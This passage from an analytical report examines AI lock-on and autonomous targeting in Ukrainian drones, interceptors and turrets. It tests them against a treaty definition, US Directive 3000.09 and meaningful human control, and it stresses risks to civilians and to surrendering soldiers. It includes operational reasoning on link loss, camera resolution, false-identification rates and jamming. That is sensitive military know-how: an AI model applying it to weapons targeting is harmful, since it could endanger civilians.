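The most widely repeated figures come from CSIS, which says autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures are based on interviews, in which people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. CSIS does not describe a trial that compared hits with and without the software. It also says the success rate rises three to four times, but its own figures imply a range of 3.5 to 8 times.

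Other estimates mostly come from people selling the technology. Azhnyuk told Kyiv Independent that one brigade's preliminary results showed a rise from 20% to 80%, but elsewhere has claimed a twofold to fourfold increase. 24 Канал cautions that the second estimate came without details of testing. In 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor also predicted a rate of about 80%.

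A smaller set of results is more informative because it includes the number of flights. In early tests, the TFL-1 hit its target ten times out of ten, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. The Nemesis brigade then bought a hundred modules and reported success in about half of its first twenty combat uses. Twenty flights are too few for a precise estimate, since ten hits would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. But the lower success rate in combat fits pilots' accounts.

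Jajcay's figures provide a rough check on the larger claims. His team hit its target in 43% of sorties and lost 31% to enemy jamming. If lock-on had turned every jammed sortie into a hit, the team would have reached 74%. It would have gained less than that, because some of those drones must have lost their link before the pilot found a target. Lock-on can also help an unskilled pilot who isn't being jammed, so 70–80% is possible. But nearly everything else would have to go right.

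The reward system may also affect the numbers. Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed kills and spend them on equipment. Scroll.media reports that a kill with a guided drone earns an extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias. That is more than half the price of the drone, so crews have a good reason to use the guidance and to credit it with kills.

Pilots were less impressed. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, a pilot from the 110th Mechanized Brigade called the technology "raw, unfinished" and said it had trouble with vehicles driving over uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. He found it most useful against targets that were already burning. In *Ukraine’s Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, published by Ukraine's Arms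 Monitor, a serviceman with the call sign Bison said that a gust near the ground could blow a drone off course, and that the algorithm could not then bring it round for another attempt.

Some of this was due to bad products. The head of Twist Robotics, a Ukrainian developer, told Euromaidan Press that cheap do-it-yourself kits sold without training in 2024 performed so poorly that soldiers lost interest in the idea. Better software has since resolved some of the complaints. In a NORDA test in summer 2025, a locked drone repeatedly caught a moving car, whatever the driver did. But the test was easy, with one slow vehicle in daylight and nothing in the way. The New York Times pointed out that the software did not have to follow a car through traffic or past parked vehicles, conditions in which a wrong lock is most likely to kill a bystander.

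A higher hit rate also doesn't show that the pilots are picking the right targets. If a pilot mistakes a farmer's truck for a Russian military truck, better guidance makes the farmer's death more likely.

### What can happen after the lock

Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) and loses its link as soon as the pilot locks on. It would fly without a link for 32 seconds to hit a stationary target 800 metres away, and for 80 seconds to hit one 2,000 metres away.

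In 32 seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 48 metres, and a car at 40 km/h covers about 350. In 80 seconds, they cover 120 metres and almost 900. A family could walk out of a house and reach the target, or a bus could arrive from well outside the picture the pilot saw. If the target is a truck driving away at 10 metres a second, the drone gains only 15 metres on it each second. A drone that locks on from 2,000 metres then takes 133 seconds to hit the truck, which by that time has travelled 1.3 kilometres and may have entered a village.

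Soldiers can surrender in much less time than that. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until surrendering. The drone's pilot may be the only person on the other side who can see a soldier's raised hands. Once the link fails, the pilot can't see them, and software built to track a person's image isn't designed to stop when that person's arms go up.

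While the link works, the pilot can call off the attack. In the NORDA test, the pilot took back control just before each impact and steered away from the car. With the TFL-1, the pilot can change the aim point or correct the attack until the link is lost, according to 24 Канал. After that, neither the pilot nor a commander can intervene. At Borysivka a second drone filmed the strike, so a crew might see a civilian approach the target and be unable to stop the attack.

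Drones usually fly without the pilot's control for less than the full 32 or 80 seconds, however, because the link doesn't usually fail at the moment of the lock. If a portable jammer near the target reaches 250 metres, a drone locked on at 2,000 metres stays under the pilot's control for the first 70 seconds and flies without it for only the last ten. A longer flight without the pilot's control is more likely when the jamming covers a wide area or hills block the signal as the drone descends.

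Pilots also have some choice about when to lock on. Against that portable jammer, a lock at 400 metres would work as well as one at 2,000, and would give the pilot 64 more seconds to examine the target before deciding. The law requires an attack to be called off if the target proves unlawful, but that duty is of little use when nobody can stop the drone, so most of the precautions have to come before the lock. A pilot who expects to lose the link should be more reluctant to attack a truck near a bus stop than one alone in a field.

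### The case for treating it as a homing missile

Drones with ordinary lock-on are classified the same way as the Azov drones. Because the pilot picks the target, the attack falls outside paragraph 25, and the drone is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 as long as its users intend to use it only for lock-on.

Meaningful human control depends more on the individual strike. A pilot who circles a truck, sees soldiers loading ammunition and locks on from 300 metres has good information that will be at most twelve seconds old on impact. This should satisfy most versions of the test, although Moyes's condition that people be able to intervene would be hard to meet if the link fails. A lock from 2,000 metres on a vehicle the pilot has barely seen is much harder to defend.

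The best argument against calling lock-on drones autonomous weapons is their similarity to fire-and-forget missiles, which armies have used for decades. An engineer at Twist Robotics described AI-guided FPV drones in 2023 as "a poor man's Javelin", according to Euromaidan Press. The gunner of a Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, locks on to a target through a sight, fires, and can take cover while the missile guides itself. It would be hard to write a definition of autonomous weapons that covered lock-on drones but not these missiles. A drone pilot may even have more control than a missile gunner, because the pilot can fly up to the target before choosing it and can turn away while the link lasts.

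This argument is convincing under the two definitions, but it leaves out how much slower the drone is than the missile. A missile flying at an assumed 150 metres a second covers 2,000 metres in about 13 seconds, while the drone takes 80. The gunner and the drone pilot make the same kind of decision, but far more can change before the drone arrives.

Drones are also cheap enough to use against a single soldier. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded immediately stops being a lawful target, while a tank is still a military object after 80 seconds, whatever its crew does. The time a drone flies on its own therefore matters more when the target is a person. Neither definition accounts for this difference, though a treaty might if states revive the proposals on the timing of attacks.

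### Four harder cases

In the simple version, the drone hits the object the pilot chose, and the pilot knew what it was. The table gives the likely results when either of these is not true, or when the drone can do more than lock on.

| Case | Paragraph 25 | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker jumps to a similar vehicle | Outside | Semi-autonomous, but malfunctioning | Lost for that strike |
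| Software re-finds a lost target by type | Outside if only the original target can match; inside if any match will do | Semi-autonomous if procedures keep other vehicles out of view; otherwise autonomous | Probably kept over a short gap, lost in a long search |
| Pilot picks a blurred shape and trusts the software | Outside if the shape is one object | Semi-autonomous, with doubtful human judgement | Lacking, unless someone else has identified the object |
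| Automatic mode present but unused | Outside for this attack, but the capability is there | Semi-autonomous if users intend only lock-on | Unaffected, if the drone cannot enter that mode by itself |

A drone's tracker can switch from the target the pilot chose to a similar object nearby, such as when two similar trucks pass each other. Something like this may have happened to the Russian Lancet that locked on to an armoured vehicle and then hit a pile of debris. The drone then hits something nobody chose, but so does a guided missile that goes astray, and people don't usually say that the missile selected a target. If every such error counted as selection, a weapon would be autonomous whenever it missed.

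Errors can still be serious when there are so many drones. The real error rate is unclear, but if, for illustration, one lock in fifty slipped to another object, 50,000 drones would produce a thousand wrong locks. A crew has meaningful control over this risk only if it knows before launch roughly how often the tracker slips and in what conditions, so that it can refuse, for example, to lock on to a truck in traffic.

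If the truck a pilot has picked disappears behind a wood, the drone has to find it again. A drone that follows a recognised object has an advantage here over one that follows pixels. Pavlov and Hunder quote a pilot with the call sign Mex, whose guidance system has a "memory bank" trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. Such a system might recognise a truck when it comes out of the wood, but that doesn't mean it can tell whether it is the truck the pilot picked.

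The length of the gap matters a great deal. At 10 metres a second, the truck can travel 30 metres in three seconds and 200 metres in twenty. If it could go in any direction, the area it might be in is about 44 times as large after the longer gap. After three seconds, a truck of the same shape in the expected place is almost certainly the same one, and the software is only continuing to track it. After twenty seconds, there may be several trucks in the area. If the drone attacks whichever one best matches "truck", the machine has selected the object it hits, and the pilot has chosen little more than a type of target.

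The directive's treatment of missiles that lock on after launch suggests a similar distinction. A simple safeguard would be to make the drone stop searching after a few seconds unless the pilot could confirm the target again. It is unclear how long the Ukrainian modules search, though this would be one of the most useful facts for a weapons reviewer.

**Pilots often have to pick targets from poor pictures.** Mex described hitting "what appeared to be" a Russian tank at the end of a 20-kilometre flight, though that wording may only be a reporter's caution. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer complained that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

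Suppose a drone's camera has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 720 pixels wide. At 2,000 metres, the picture covers a strip 4,000 metres across, so a truck seven metres long is about one pixel wide. The truck is about three pixels wide at 800 metres and thirteen at 200 metres. Enlarging a poor picture adds no detail, so locking on from long range must depend on a narrower lens or a better camera.

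The software works from the same picture as the pilot, so trusting it doesn't solve this problem. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said that detection became much less reliable when a target covered only a few pixels. An officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed targets that good pilots could see.

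A pilot who approves a square on the screen without seeing what is inside it has still selected a target under both definitions, but has hardly made the informed decision that the directive expects of operators.

Mex explained that if he set a point while 2–3 kilometres from a car, his system's guidance would "already adjust to it". If there is one car near the point, the software is correcting the pilot's aim, but if there are four, it may be selecting which one to attack. Unless the pilot had determined all four as a specific group, the attack would then start to resemble one that paragraph 25 covers.

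**The automatic mode is unused.** The Fourth Law plans five stages of autonomy, with terminal guidance first and target detection and engagement third, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025). A company could therefore ship a drone with a search function that its users have not yet adopted. As with the two-mode drones discussed earlier, the pilot's choice keeps the attack outside paragraph 25, but a legal review would still have to cover the search function.

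Auterion expects to give the Shrike drones the ability to fly as swarms through a later software update, with no new hardware. That possibility shouldn't affect how the drones are classified now, because otherwise almost any drone with a camera and a computer would count as autonomous. But the update could change 50,000 drones at once, so it ought to trigger a new review.

An unused search mode is most worrying when the drone can switch to it without a command. If a drone loses the truck its pilot picked and automatically starts looking for any other truck, it is using its search mode, even though the pilot only selected lock-on.

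The same lock-on software can also fly a drone into a target that other software has chosen. SmallSat News (2026) describes NORDA's Underdog being paired with SwarmOS, which lets several drones detect and classify targets and assign them among themselves. Underdog then flies each drone into its assigned target, much as it does after a pilot's click. These are still lock-on strikes if a person approves each target. Without that approval, the combination is an autonomous weapon under both definitions, although the last 2,000 metres of the flight may look the same.

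## Drones that search for a type of target themselves

Since 2023, manufacturers and journalists have reported that some Ukrainian drones find a target after launch and attack it without a pilot choosing it. A drone that does this fits both definitions of an autonomous weapon. There is fairly good evidence that Ukrainian companies can build such drones, but much less evidence that units regularly use them this way.

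### The Saker Scout

The first reports were about the Saker Scout, a quadcopter that can carry a 3-kilogram warhead up to 12 kilometres. Its maker originally intended it for civilian jobs such as monitoring crops. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?*, the drone entered service in September 2023 with two autonomous modes. In one, it searched an area and reported what it found. In the other, it identified and attacked targets by itself. Company officials confirmed that Ukrainian forces had used this second mode.

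The press treated this as the first battlefield use of "killer robots". Unmanned Airspace found some truth in the claim but called it "somewhat spurious", because artillery shells also kill soldiers whom nobody individually ordered killed. But a gunner chooses where to aim a shell, even if they may not know who it will hit. In attack mode, the Saker Scout would itself choose among the vehicles it found.

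It probably didn't do so often. The drone news site DroneXL (2023) reported that the autonomous mode had been used minimally, and that the drone could also find targets for FPV teams, who checked them and attacked manually. A military expert quoted in Espreso's *Saker Scout AI drone opens era of powerful changes on battlefield* described its main task as entering a specified area, recognising a target and sending attack drones there. If a pilot checks the target before the strike, the Scout does much the same job as the software that marks targets in reconnaissance video. But the expert added that the Scout could control FPV drones itself. If it found a tank and directed an FPV drone into the tank without anyone checking the target, the two drones would be "operating together" in the sense of paragraph 25, and the pair would be an autonomous weapon.

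Such drones did not come into wide use. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still said that they needed an operator for tasks including identifying the target. Euromaidan Press later interviewed more than a dozen developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts, and concluded that no weapon yet navigated, detected, selected and struck entirely by itself. One interviewee, a National Guard drone developer known as Walrus, said that both sides already had this capability but weren't using it widely.

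These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a drone can find and hit a tank in a demonstration without being reliable enough for a brigade to use every day. Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible, but that mass deployment was nowhere in sight. In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* treated a later claim, about a 2024 test, as the only evidence that drones had killed soldiers with no person in the loop, evidently not counting the Saker Scout reports.

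### The Bumblebee

The Bumblebee's combat record is better documented, but it doesn't show the drone choosing its own targets. In the Borysivka strike that The New York Times reported, the crew chose a building to attack, and the software flew only the last part of the attack.

The manufacturer's count of more than 1,000 combat flights comes from the same newspaper report as the account of the strike, so websites that repeat both claims don't independently confirm either. The count covers flights. It doesn't measure how many drones hit anything, how many pilots used the lock, or in how many attacks the machine selected the target.

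Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces have received tens of thousands of Bumblebee V1 drones, a source close to Perennial Autonomy confirmed in April (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*). The source said that the AI identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from", and that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. The company has reasons to want people to believe this, but it fits what happened at Borysivka.

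On this evidence, a Bumblebee strike falls outside paragraph 25 and the drone is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. The source described the drone as "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous". Paragraph 25 starts from what a weapon can do, so a reviewer would want to know whether the company built the drone without the ability to attack unprompted or switched that ability off.

### Carriers and long-range drones

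Onboard target recognition is more useful when a drone flies far from its operator, because the link may fail long before the drone arrives. The GOGOL-M, made by the Ukrainian company Strategy Force Solutions, is a carrier drone that releases two FPV attack drones and has a claimed range of up to 300 kilometres. 112.ua's *Ukraine First Used AI Drones Against Russia* reports that the company announced it had completed its first autonomous missions against Russian targets. The company says a mission costs $10,000, compared with $3–5 million for the missile systems previously needed.

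Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $10K drone motherships with laser vision replace $5M missiles* reports that the company makes 50 carriers and 400 attack drones a month. That is eight attack drones for every carrier, so the company presumably expects each carrier to make several trips. The system is past the prototype stage, but we can't tell from production figures who chose the targets. In an "autonomous mission", the attack drone might fly by itself to a radar that analysts had found on a satellite image, or it might select the target itself by searching an area for any radar.

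The Hornet is also hard to classify. This fixed-wing drone, made by the American company Swift Beat, attacks Russian supply lines around Donetsk city. According to the website Trench Art, it recognises military targets automatically and can steer itself to a precise hit after the operator loses contact. A good lock-on drone can do both, so this description doesn't show whether the Hornet is an autonomous weapon. It would be one if it could also find and attack a target after losing contact.

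Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Is Fielding New AI-Capable Drones That Can’t Be Detected or Jammed* reports a claim by the mayor of Russian-occupied Horlivka that AI, not an operator, controls new Ukrainian drones known as "Martians". Kyiv had not confirmed this, and a Russian war correspondent called AI control only a theory. People on the ground who see a drone dive at a truck can't tell whether someone 80 kilometres away picked the truck through a satellite link.

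The closest match to a drone that hunts within an area is a kit made by the Ukrainian company ZIR System and described by CSIS. It detects targets automatically and locks on from a kilometre away. Users can also upload a mission to locate and "neutralize" targets within a specified zone, which the drone can carry out without communications. However, CSIS presents this as a step towards the company's goal of full autonomy. The only test it reports is a three-mile flight in which the drone returned to its starting point without GPS, which provides no evidence about whether the drone attacks the right targets.

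ZIR's software recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as infantry, trucks and tanks. Recognising civilian vehicles may help the software avoid attacking them, but the same labels could also be used to select them as targets. A reviewer would therefore need to know who decides which labels are targets and whether a crew can change that choice in the field.

Ukraine's longest-range drones seem to do less of their own targeting than their range would suggest. The Lyutyi reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flies parts of its route by itself, but CSIS describes its final approach as mainly manual. Before a mission, one operator received a 15–20 page document that described the target and gave a minute-by-minute plan. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, because the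 drones spend so long flying over Russian cities and civilians.

### A picture of one target

A drone can search for a target without selecting it. Kyiv Independent reported a test in western Ukraine in which a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car from every angle. The team passed the pictures to a D4, a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about twenty minutes, but it corrected itself and reached the car without anyone touching the controls. In effect, this extended lock-on to a hundred kilometres or more, though it was still being tested.

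The D4 did a lot of searching, but people had chosen the car. People have also chosen the target when a drone carries a picture of one warehouse and compares it with images from its camera. Some cruise missiles have worked this way for decades. Because people determined the specific target, such attacks fall outside paragraph 25, however advanced the matching software is.

This reasoning is more reliable for a warehouse than for a car, because the warehouse will still be there when the drone arrives and an identical one is unlikely to have replaced it. In the twenty minutes that the D4 spent off course, a car travelling at 40 km/h could have gone 13 kilometres, and another of the same model could have parked in its space. Hitting the second car would be a mistake if the software was meant to identify one individual car, but if it accepts anything of roughly the same shape, the order has become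 one to attack any similar car.

The people inside a building may change. Soldiers can leave a warehouse and a family can shelter there, and even a perfect match with last week's photograph would not show either change.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, is harder to classify. Ukraine says that when drones lost their signal, their software found and struck aircraft, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. Kateryna Stepanenko, a researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russia afterwards repainted its planes and put tyres on them to make them look less like the images preloaded into a drone.

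An image of a bomber may match every bomber of that type. If planners had decided from recent pictures to attack the bombers parked at one base, those aircraft would probably count as a specific group, whichever one a drone picked. If a pilot had chosen an aircraft before the signal failed, the attack was ordinary lock-on. The drone would choose the target itself, in the sense of paragraph 25, only if the order was to hit any bomber of that type wherever the drone found one.

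The table shows how the likely result changes with what people determine before launch.

| Order to the drone | What people have determined | Paragraph 25 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the warehouse in this picture | One fixed building | Outside | Semi-autonomous |
| Hit the car in these photographs | One object that can move | Outside if only that car can match | Semi-autonomous if procedures keep similar cars out of view |
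| Hit any of the bombers we have seen at this base | A particular group | Probably outside | Probably semi-autonomous |
| Hit any tank in this box | An area and a type | Inside | Autonomous |

### "Any tank in this box"

Suppose a commander draws a two-by-three-kilometre box on the map, sets the target type to "tank" and gives a drone twenty minutes to search. Nobody has seen a tank there today. The drone loses its link to the operator on the way, finds two tanks in the box and attacks the nearer one.

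**Under paragraph 25, this is an autonomous weapon.** The drone can kill the tank's crew, and it identified, selected and engaged the tank without its operator stepping in. The first sentence of sub-paragraph (a) covers this situation even though the commander decided a good deal beforehand, because a target type is one of the "characteristics" that people can fix in advance and the weapon will still meet the description. The chair's explanation of target groups also rules out treating a category such as "tanks" as a specific group.

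This rule makes sense because the commander's order did not distinguish one tank from the other. If the two tanks had swapped places before the drone arrived, it would have hit the other one under the same order. If a pilot had instead picked a tank on screen, the drone would have been meant to follow that tank wherever it went.

A smaller search box doesn't by itself mean that a person has chosen the target. If nobody knows what is at a crossroads, an order to hit any tank within 200 metres of it still leaves the choice to the drone. But if a reconnaissance crew has just found three tanks under some trees and the commander draws the box round them, they are a particular group that a person has determined, and the box only gives the drone their location. That attack would fall outside paragraph 25, even though the drone received the same order and ran the same software.

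This would be easy to abuse, since a unit could claim after any strike that it had a particular formation in mind. Others could check that claim if the crew recorded before launch which tanks it had seen, where and when. The record would not cover a fourth tank that drives under the trees while the drone is on its way. The drone might attack that tank, and the states have not settled how long a person's choice of target remains valid.

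**Under Directive 3000.09, the drone is also autonomous**, because an operator who names a general class of targets has not selected a target. The rule for missiles that find their target after launch could exempt the drone only if procedures made it likely to come across only tanks the operator had selected. That would be hard to ensure during a twenty-minute search, because another tank could drive into the box from far outside it.

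Like the truck-hunting drone discussed earlier, an American version would need the senior review. The limits on area and time would count in its favour if testing showed that the drone kept to them.

**Meaningful human control depends mostly on what the commander knows about the box.** Suppose the software recognises 70% of the tanks in view and mistakes 2% of other vehicles for tanks. The 70% is the ministry's figure for Avengers, which runs on much better computers than a small drone carries, and the 2% is invented. The table gives the average results for three boxes.

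| Contents of the box | Tanks marked correctly | Other vehicles marked as tanks | Share of marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with 4 tanks and 5 other vehicles | 2.8 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Village road with 1 tank and 50 other vehicles | 0.7 | 1.0 | 59% |
| Village road with no tanks and 50 other vehicles | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |

The drone and the order are the same in all three rows. In the field, the software is nearly always right when it marks a tank, but on the village road it is more often wrong. A commander therefore can't tell from a manufacturer's accuracy figure how risky a search will be. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its model could identify Russian targets with over 80% certainty. Even if that is right, the share of mistakes in a particular box depends on what else is in it.

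The risk also depends on the type of target. If a drone searching for tanks attacks a decoy or a burnt-out tank, only the drone may be lost, but a drone searching for trucks or people could identify its target type correctly and still kill civilians. Even with tanks, the commander has to keep Ukrainian ones out of the search area, because both armies use Soviet-designed models.

A time limit on the search keeps the drone from acting on old information. If a reconnaissance crew has watched the field for the past half-hour and seen no civilians, that information is still fairly recent during a ten-minute search, but three hours into a search the operator would be guessing that the field is still clear. The limit only works if the drone then stops safely instead of attacking the best available match as its battery runs out.

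An order to search a well-chosen field briefly for tanks could satisfy Horowitz and Scharre's version of the test, and it also fits the approach of the SIPRI and ICRC study. Moyes's condition that people be able to intervene is no longer met once the link is lost. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition would not be met if a tank's crew had climbed out with their hands up, because the drone would attack anyway.

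Article 36's demand for moral reasoning about each attack is the hardest to meet. A one-way drone makes this a little easier because it can strike only once. It is much less plausible that a person has reasoned about each attack if the commander sends twenty drones into the box after a single decision, or uses a bomber drone that keeps searching after its first strike. The order should fail every version of the test over the village road, since the commander would have reason to expect the drone to hit something other than a tank.

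### Interceptor drones and automatic turrets

Software that picks targets quickly is also useful to Ukraine for shooting down Russian attack drones. Interceptor drones have to cover a large country with few operators, and the Shahed-type drones they chase have begun to manoeuvre. The case for automating the chase, according to the Kyiv Independent's article, is that software on the interceptor can react at once, while a pilot has to cope with a lagging link and can't feel the wind.

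When that article appeared, Azhnyuk said that interceptors still relied on FPV technology and that most Ukrainian ones lacked the AI in Merops, an interceptor from Eric Schmidt's company. By May 2026 interceptors accounted for nearly 30% of aerial kills, and UNITED24 Media reported that their success rate with AI assistance was as high as 95%. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also runs a secure data service for training AI models, with a focus on intercepting aerial targets, and more than 100 companies have access to it.

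Automatic gun turrets do a similar job over a shorter distance. Euromaidan Press gives the Ukrainian Sky Sentinel as an example. CSIS reports that recognition software greatly improves a turret's aim. The Fourth Law's plan is more ambitious. Sentry drones in front of a trench would watch the sky, launch themselves at incoming FPV drones, and ram them or explode nearby.

A turret with a range of 1,500 metres would have 30 seconds to hit an attack drone flying straight at it at an assumed 50 metres a second, and ten seconds to hit a jet-powered one flying at 150 metres a second. An operator might be able to approve one target in that time, but not eight arriving together.

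**The "loss of life" wording is hard to apply to turrets and interceptors that destroy attack drones.** Destroying an attack drone kills no one directly, because nobody is on board. But paragraph 25 concerns what a weapon is capable of, and under (b) a weapon still fits the description even when a particular use of it kills nobody. On the broadest reading, turrets and interceptors meet the wording because a turret's bullets and an interceptor's explosive could both kill a person.

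A narrower reading seems better. The system must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "in a way that results in loss ...", so the death must result from an attack the system can choose to make. A turret whose software can select only small drones in the air isn't capable of that in any ordinary sense, though falling wreckage might kill someone. This argument depends on what the software can do, so it is consistent with the chair's ruling that a weapon's intended purpose is irrelevant. It would fail if the turret could lower its gun and select soldiers, or if the software could mistake a crewed light aircraft for a drone.

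Whether an air defence weapon fits the description also depends on who picks the target. If an operator sees a Shahed on radar and sends an interceptor after it, a person has determined the specific target. An operator who sees eight drones approaching together and orders a turret to stop them has probably determined a specific group, much like the convoy on the road. But someone who switches on a turret in the evening to shoot at any drone that appears overnight has given it only a type of target and an area. Interceptors should normally fall outside the description anyway, because the ministry's current rules require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media.

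**Directive 3000.09 more directly covers a turret that selects drones by itself.** It classes the turret as an autonomous weapon, whether or not anyone could die. But a turret defending an air base or a truck with soldiers inside should be exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises it and it selects only materiel, because the directive exempts such defenses of staffed bases and crewed vehicles.

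The Fourth Law's sentry drones might qualify too, if a trench full of soldiers counts as a staffed site and someone can call the drones back. An interceptor that picks out Shaheds by itself over open country is less likely to qualify, because it isn't guarding a particular base or vehicle. It would probably need the full review under the American rules, even though it is one of the least troubling weapons in this group.

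Meaningful human control is also easier to keep in the air than on a road. Ukraine's airspace has been closed to civilian flights since February 2022, so nearly everything in the sky is military, and attack drones carry no one who could surrender. The main risks are hitting Ukrainian drones and harming people on the ground with falling debris. An operator can limit both by choosing where and when the weapon may fire, for example by waiting until a Shahed that is heading elsewhere has passed a town before intercepting it.

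These advantages disappear if the weapon targets a drone's crew instead of the drone. The US Army has been assessing the Bumblebee for defence against drones, and an American officer quoted by Rozouvan said soldiers can use it to destroy a hostile drone in the air or to follow it back to its launch point and identify the operator. An autonomous version that attacked what it found at the launch point would be selecting a person. That would plainly meet the "loss of life" wording, and the American exemption would no longer apply.

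## Ukraine's own rule and the reported test without human approval

Ukraine's closest equivalent to a declared limit on autonomous weapons is its requirement that a person verify an interceptor's target. According to a Ukrainian drone developer, ten drones attacked Russian soldiers without this check in a 2024 test. Both the rule and the test are less clear than most press reports suggest.

### A rule without a public text

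Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and, when CSIS wrote, no written strategy for automation. Its military wanted to automate as much of the fighting as was useful and leave people only the decision to engage.

Reports from 2026 describe a firmer rule but differ on what it forbids. According to UNITED24 Media, the Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. The same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the researcher Gerald Mako describes a ban on any use of AI during the final stage of interception. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting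 of humans in the final stage. The table shows what each version would mean if the ministry applied it literally.

| Reported version | Lock-on after a pilot picks the target | Drone searches for soldiers itself | Interceptor picks out Shaheds itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must verify the target (UNITED24 Media) | Allowed, if the pilot's choice counts as verification | Forbidden | Forbidden |
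| No AI in the final stage (Small Wars Journal) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No fully autonomous targeting of humans (Tom's Hardware) | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

Mako's version can't be right as worded, because Ukrainian forces routinely use AI in the final stage. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* reports that Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's Defence AI Center, has described software that steers drones onto their targets in the last seconds.

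The word "interception" usually refers to stopping something in flight, so the ministry may have written the rule only for drones that shoot down other drones. If so, Ukraine would have stricter rules for destroying Shahed drones than for killing soldiers.

The rule's text does not seem to be public, and its date and legal status are unclear. It could be a formal order, a condition for buying weapons, or just a practice that officials describe as a rule. Its legal status matters because the ministry could probably waive an internal instruction without telling anyone, which would be harder with a law.

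Whatever the rule's status, people who use drones unlawfully can be prosecuted. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025) explains that treaties and Ukraine's Criminal Code make operators responsible for unlawful attacks they carry out. Commanders are responsible for unlawful orders they give or approve, and for failing to act on violations they knew or should have known about. If a drone picks its own targets, no operator has chosen whom to attack, so the commander who approved the launch would probably bear the most responsibility.

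### Officials' statements and Ukraine's votes

Senior officials want much more automation, but most do not call for machines to make the final decision. Tsvok told the Associated Press that AI could automate "parts of the kill chain", and that the aim was battlefield efficiency, not "100% autonomy". According to RBC-Ukraine, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the future of war belonged to autonomous systems. But the systems he described would detect targets faster, analyse situations and "help make decisions", so a person could still make them.

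Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, was less careful to mention a human role. At a conference on drone autonomy in Lviv, he said that the future of the battlefield depended on fully integrated systems and automated decision-making, according to Ukrinform's *Deputy commander-in-chief of AFU* (2026). He may have meant decisions about which sensor or weapon to use as well as decisions to kill. Commander-in-Chief Oleksandr Syrskyi has been more cautious, warning that AI "can make mistakes" even though it is in use virtually everywhere, as Kyiv Independent reported.

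Ukraine has been less committed to new international rules than Mako suggests by writing that it has supported resolutions on the human role in the use of force. On 2 December 2024 it abstained on the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and the United States voted in favour. Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that many of the abstaining countries had been investing heavily in military AI. The vote doesn't show why each country abstained, but those that feel threatened by Russia might well not want to limit weapons they could soon need.

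It is unclear whether Ukraine has changed its position since. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Thirteen countries had abstained a year earlier, so some must have changed their vote or stayed away, but Ukraine may not have been one of them.

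Ukraine's stance at the November 2026 Review Conference is also unclear. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters halfway through the conference. Knowing whether Ukraine was among them would be a better guide to its policy than its 2024 abstention. The most recent clear evidence is narrower and comes from the September talks on paragraph 25, where Ukraine could support the British proposal that people determine the "circumstances of engagement" as well as the target. A drone that hunted for soldiers by itself would have trouble meeting that condition.

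### The claim about ten drones

The report of a test without human approval first appeared in New Scientist on 10 June 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's web page *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats the article's headline. Matthew Sparkes wrote the article, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Articles in Mako and UNITED24 Media followed in August, and both rely on the same source.

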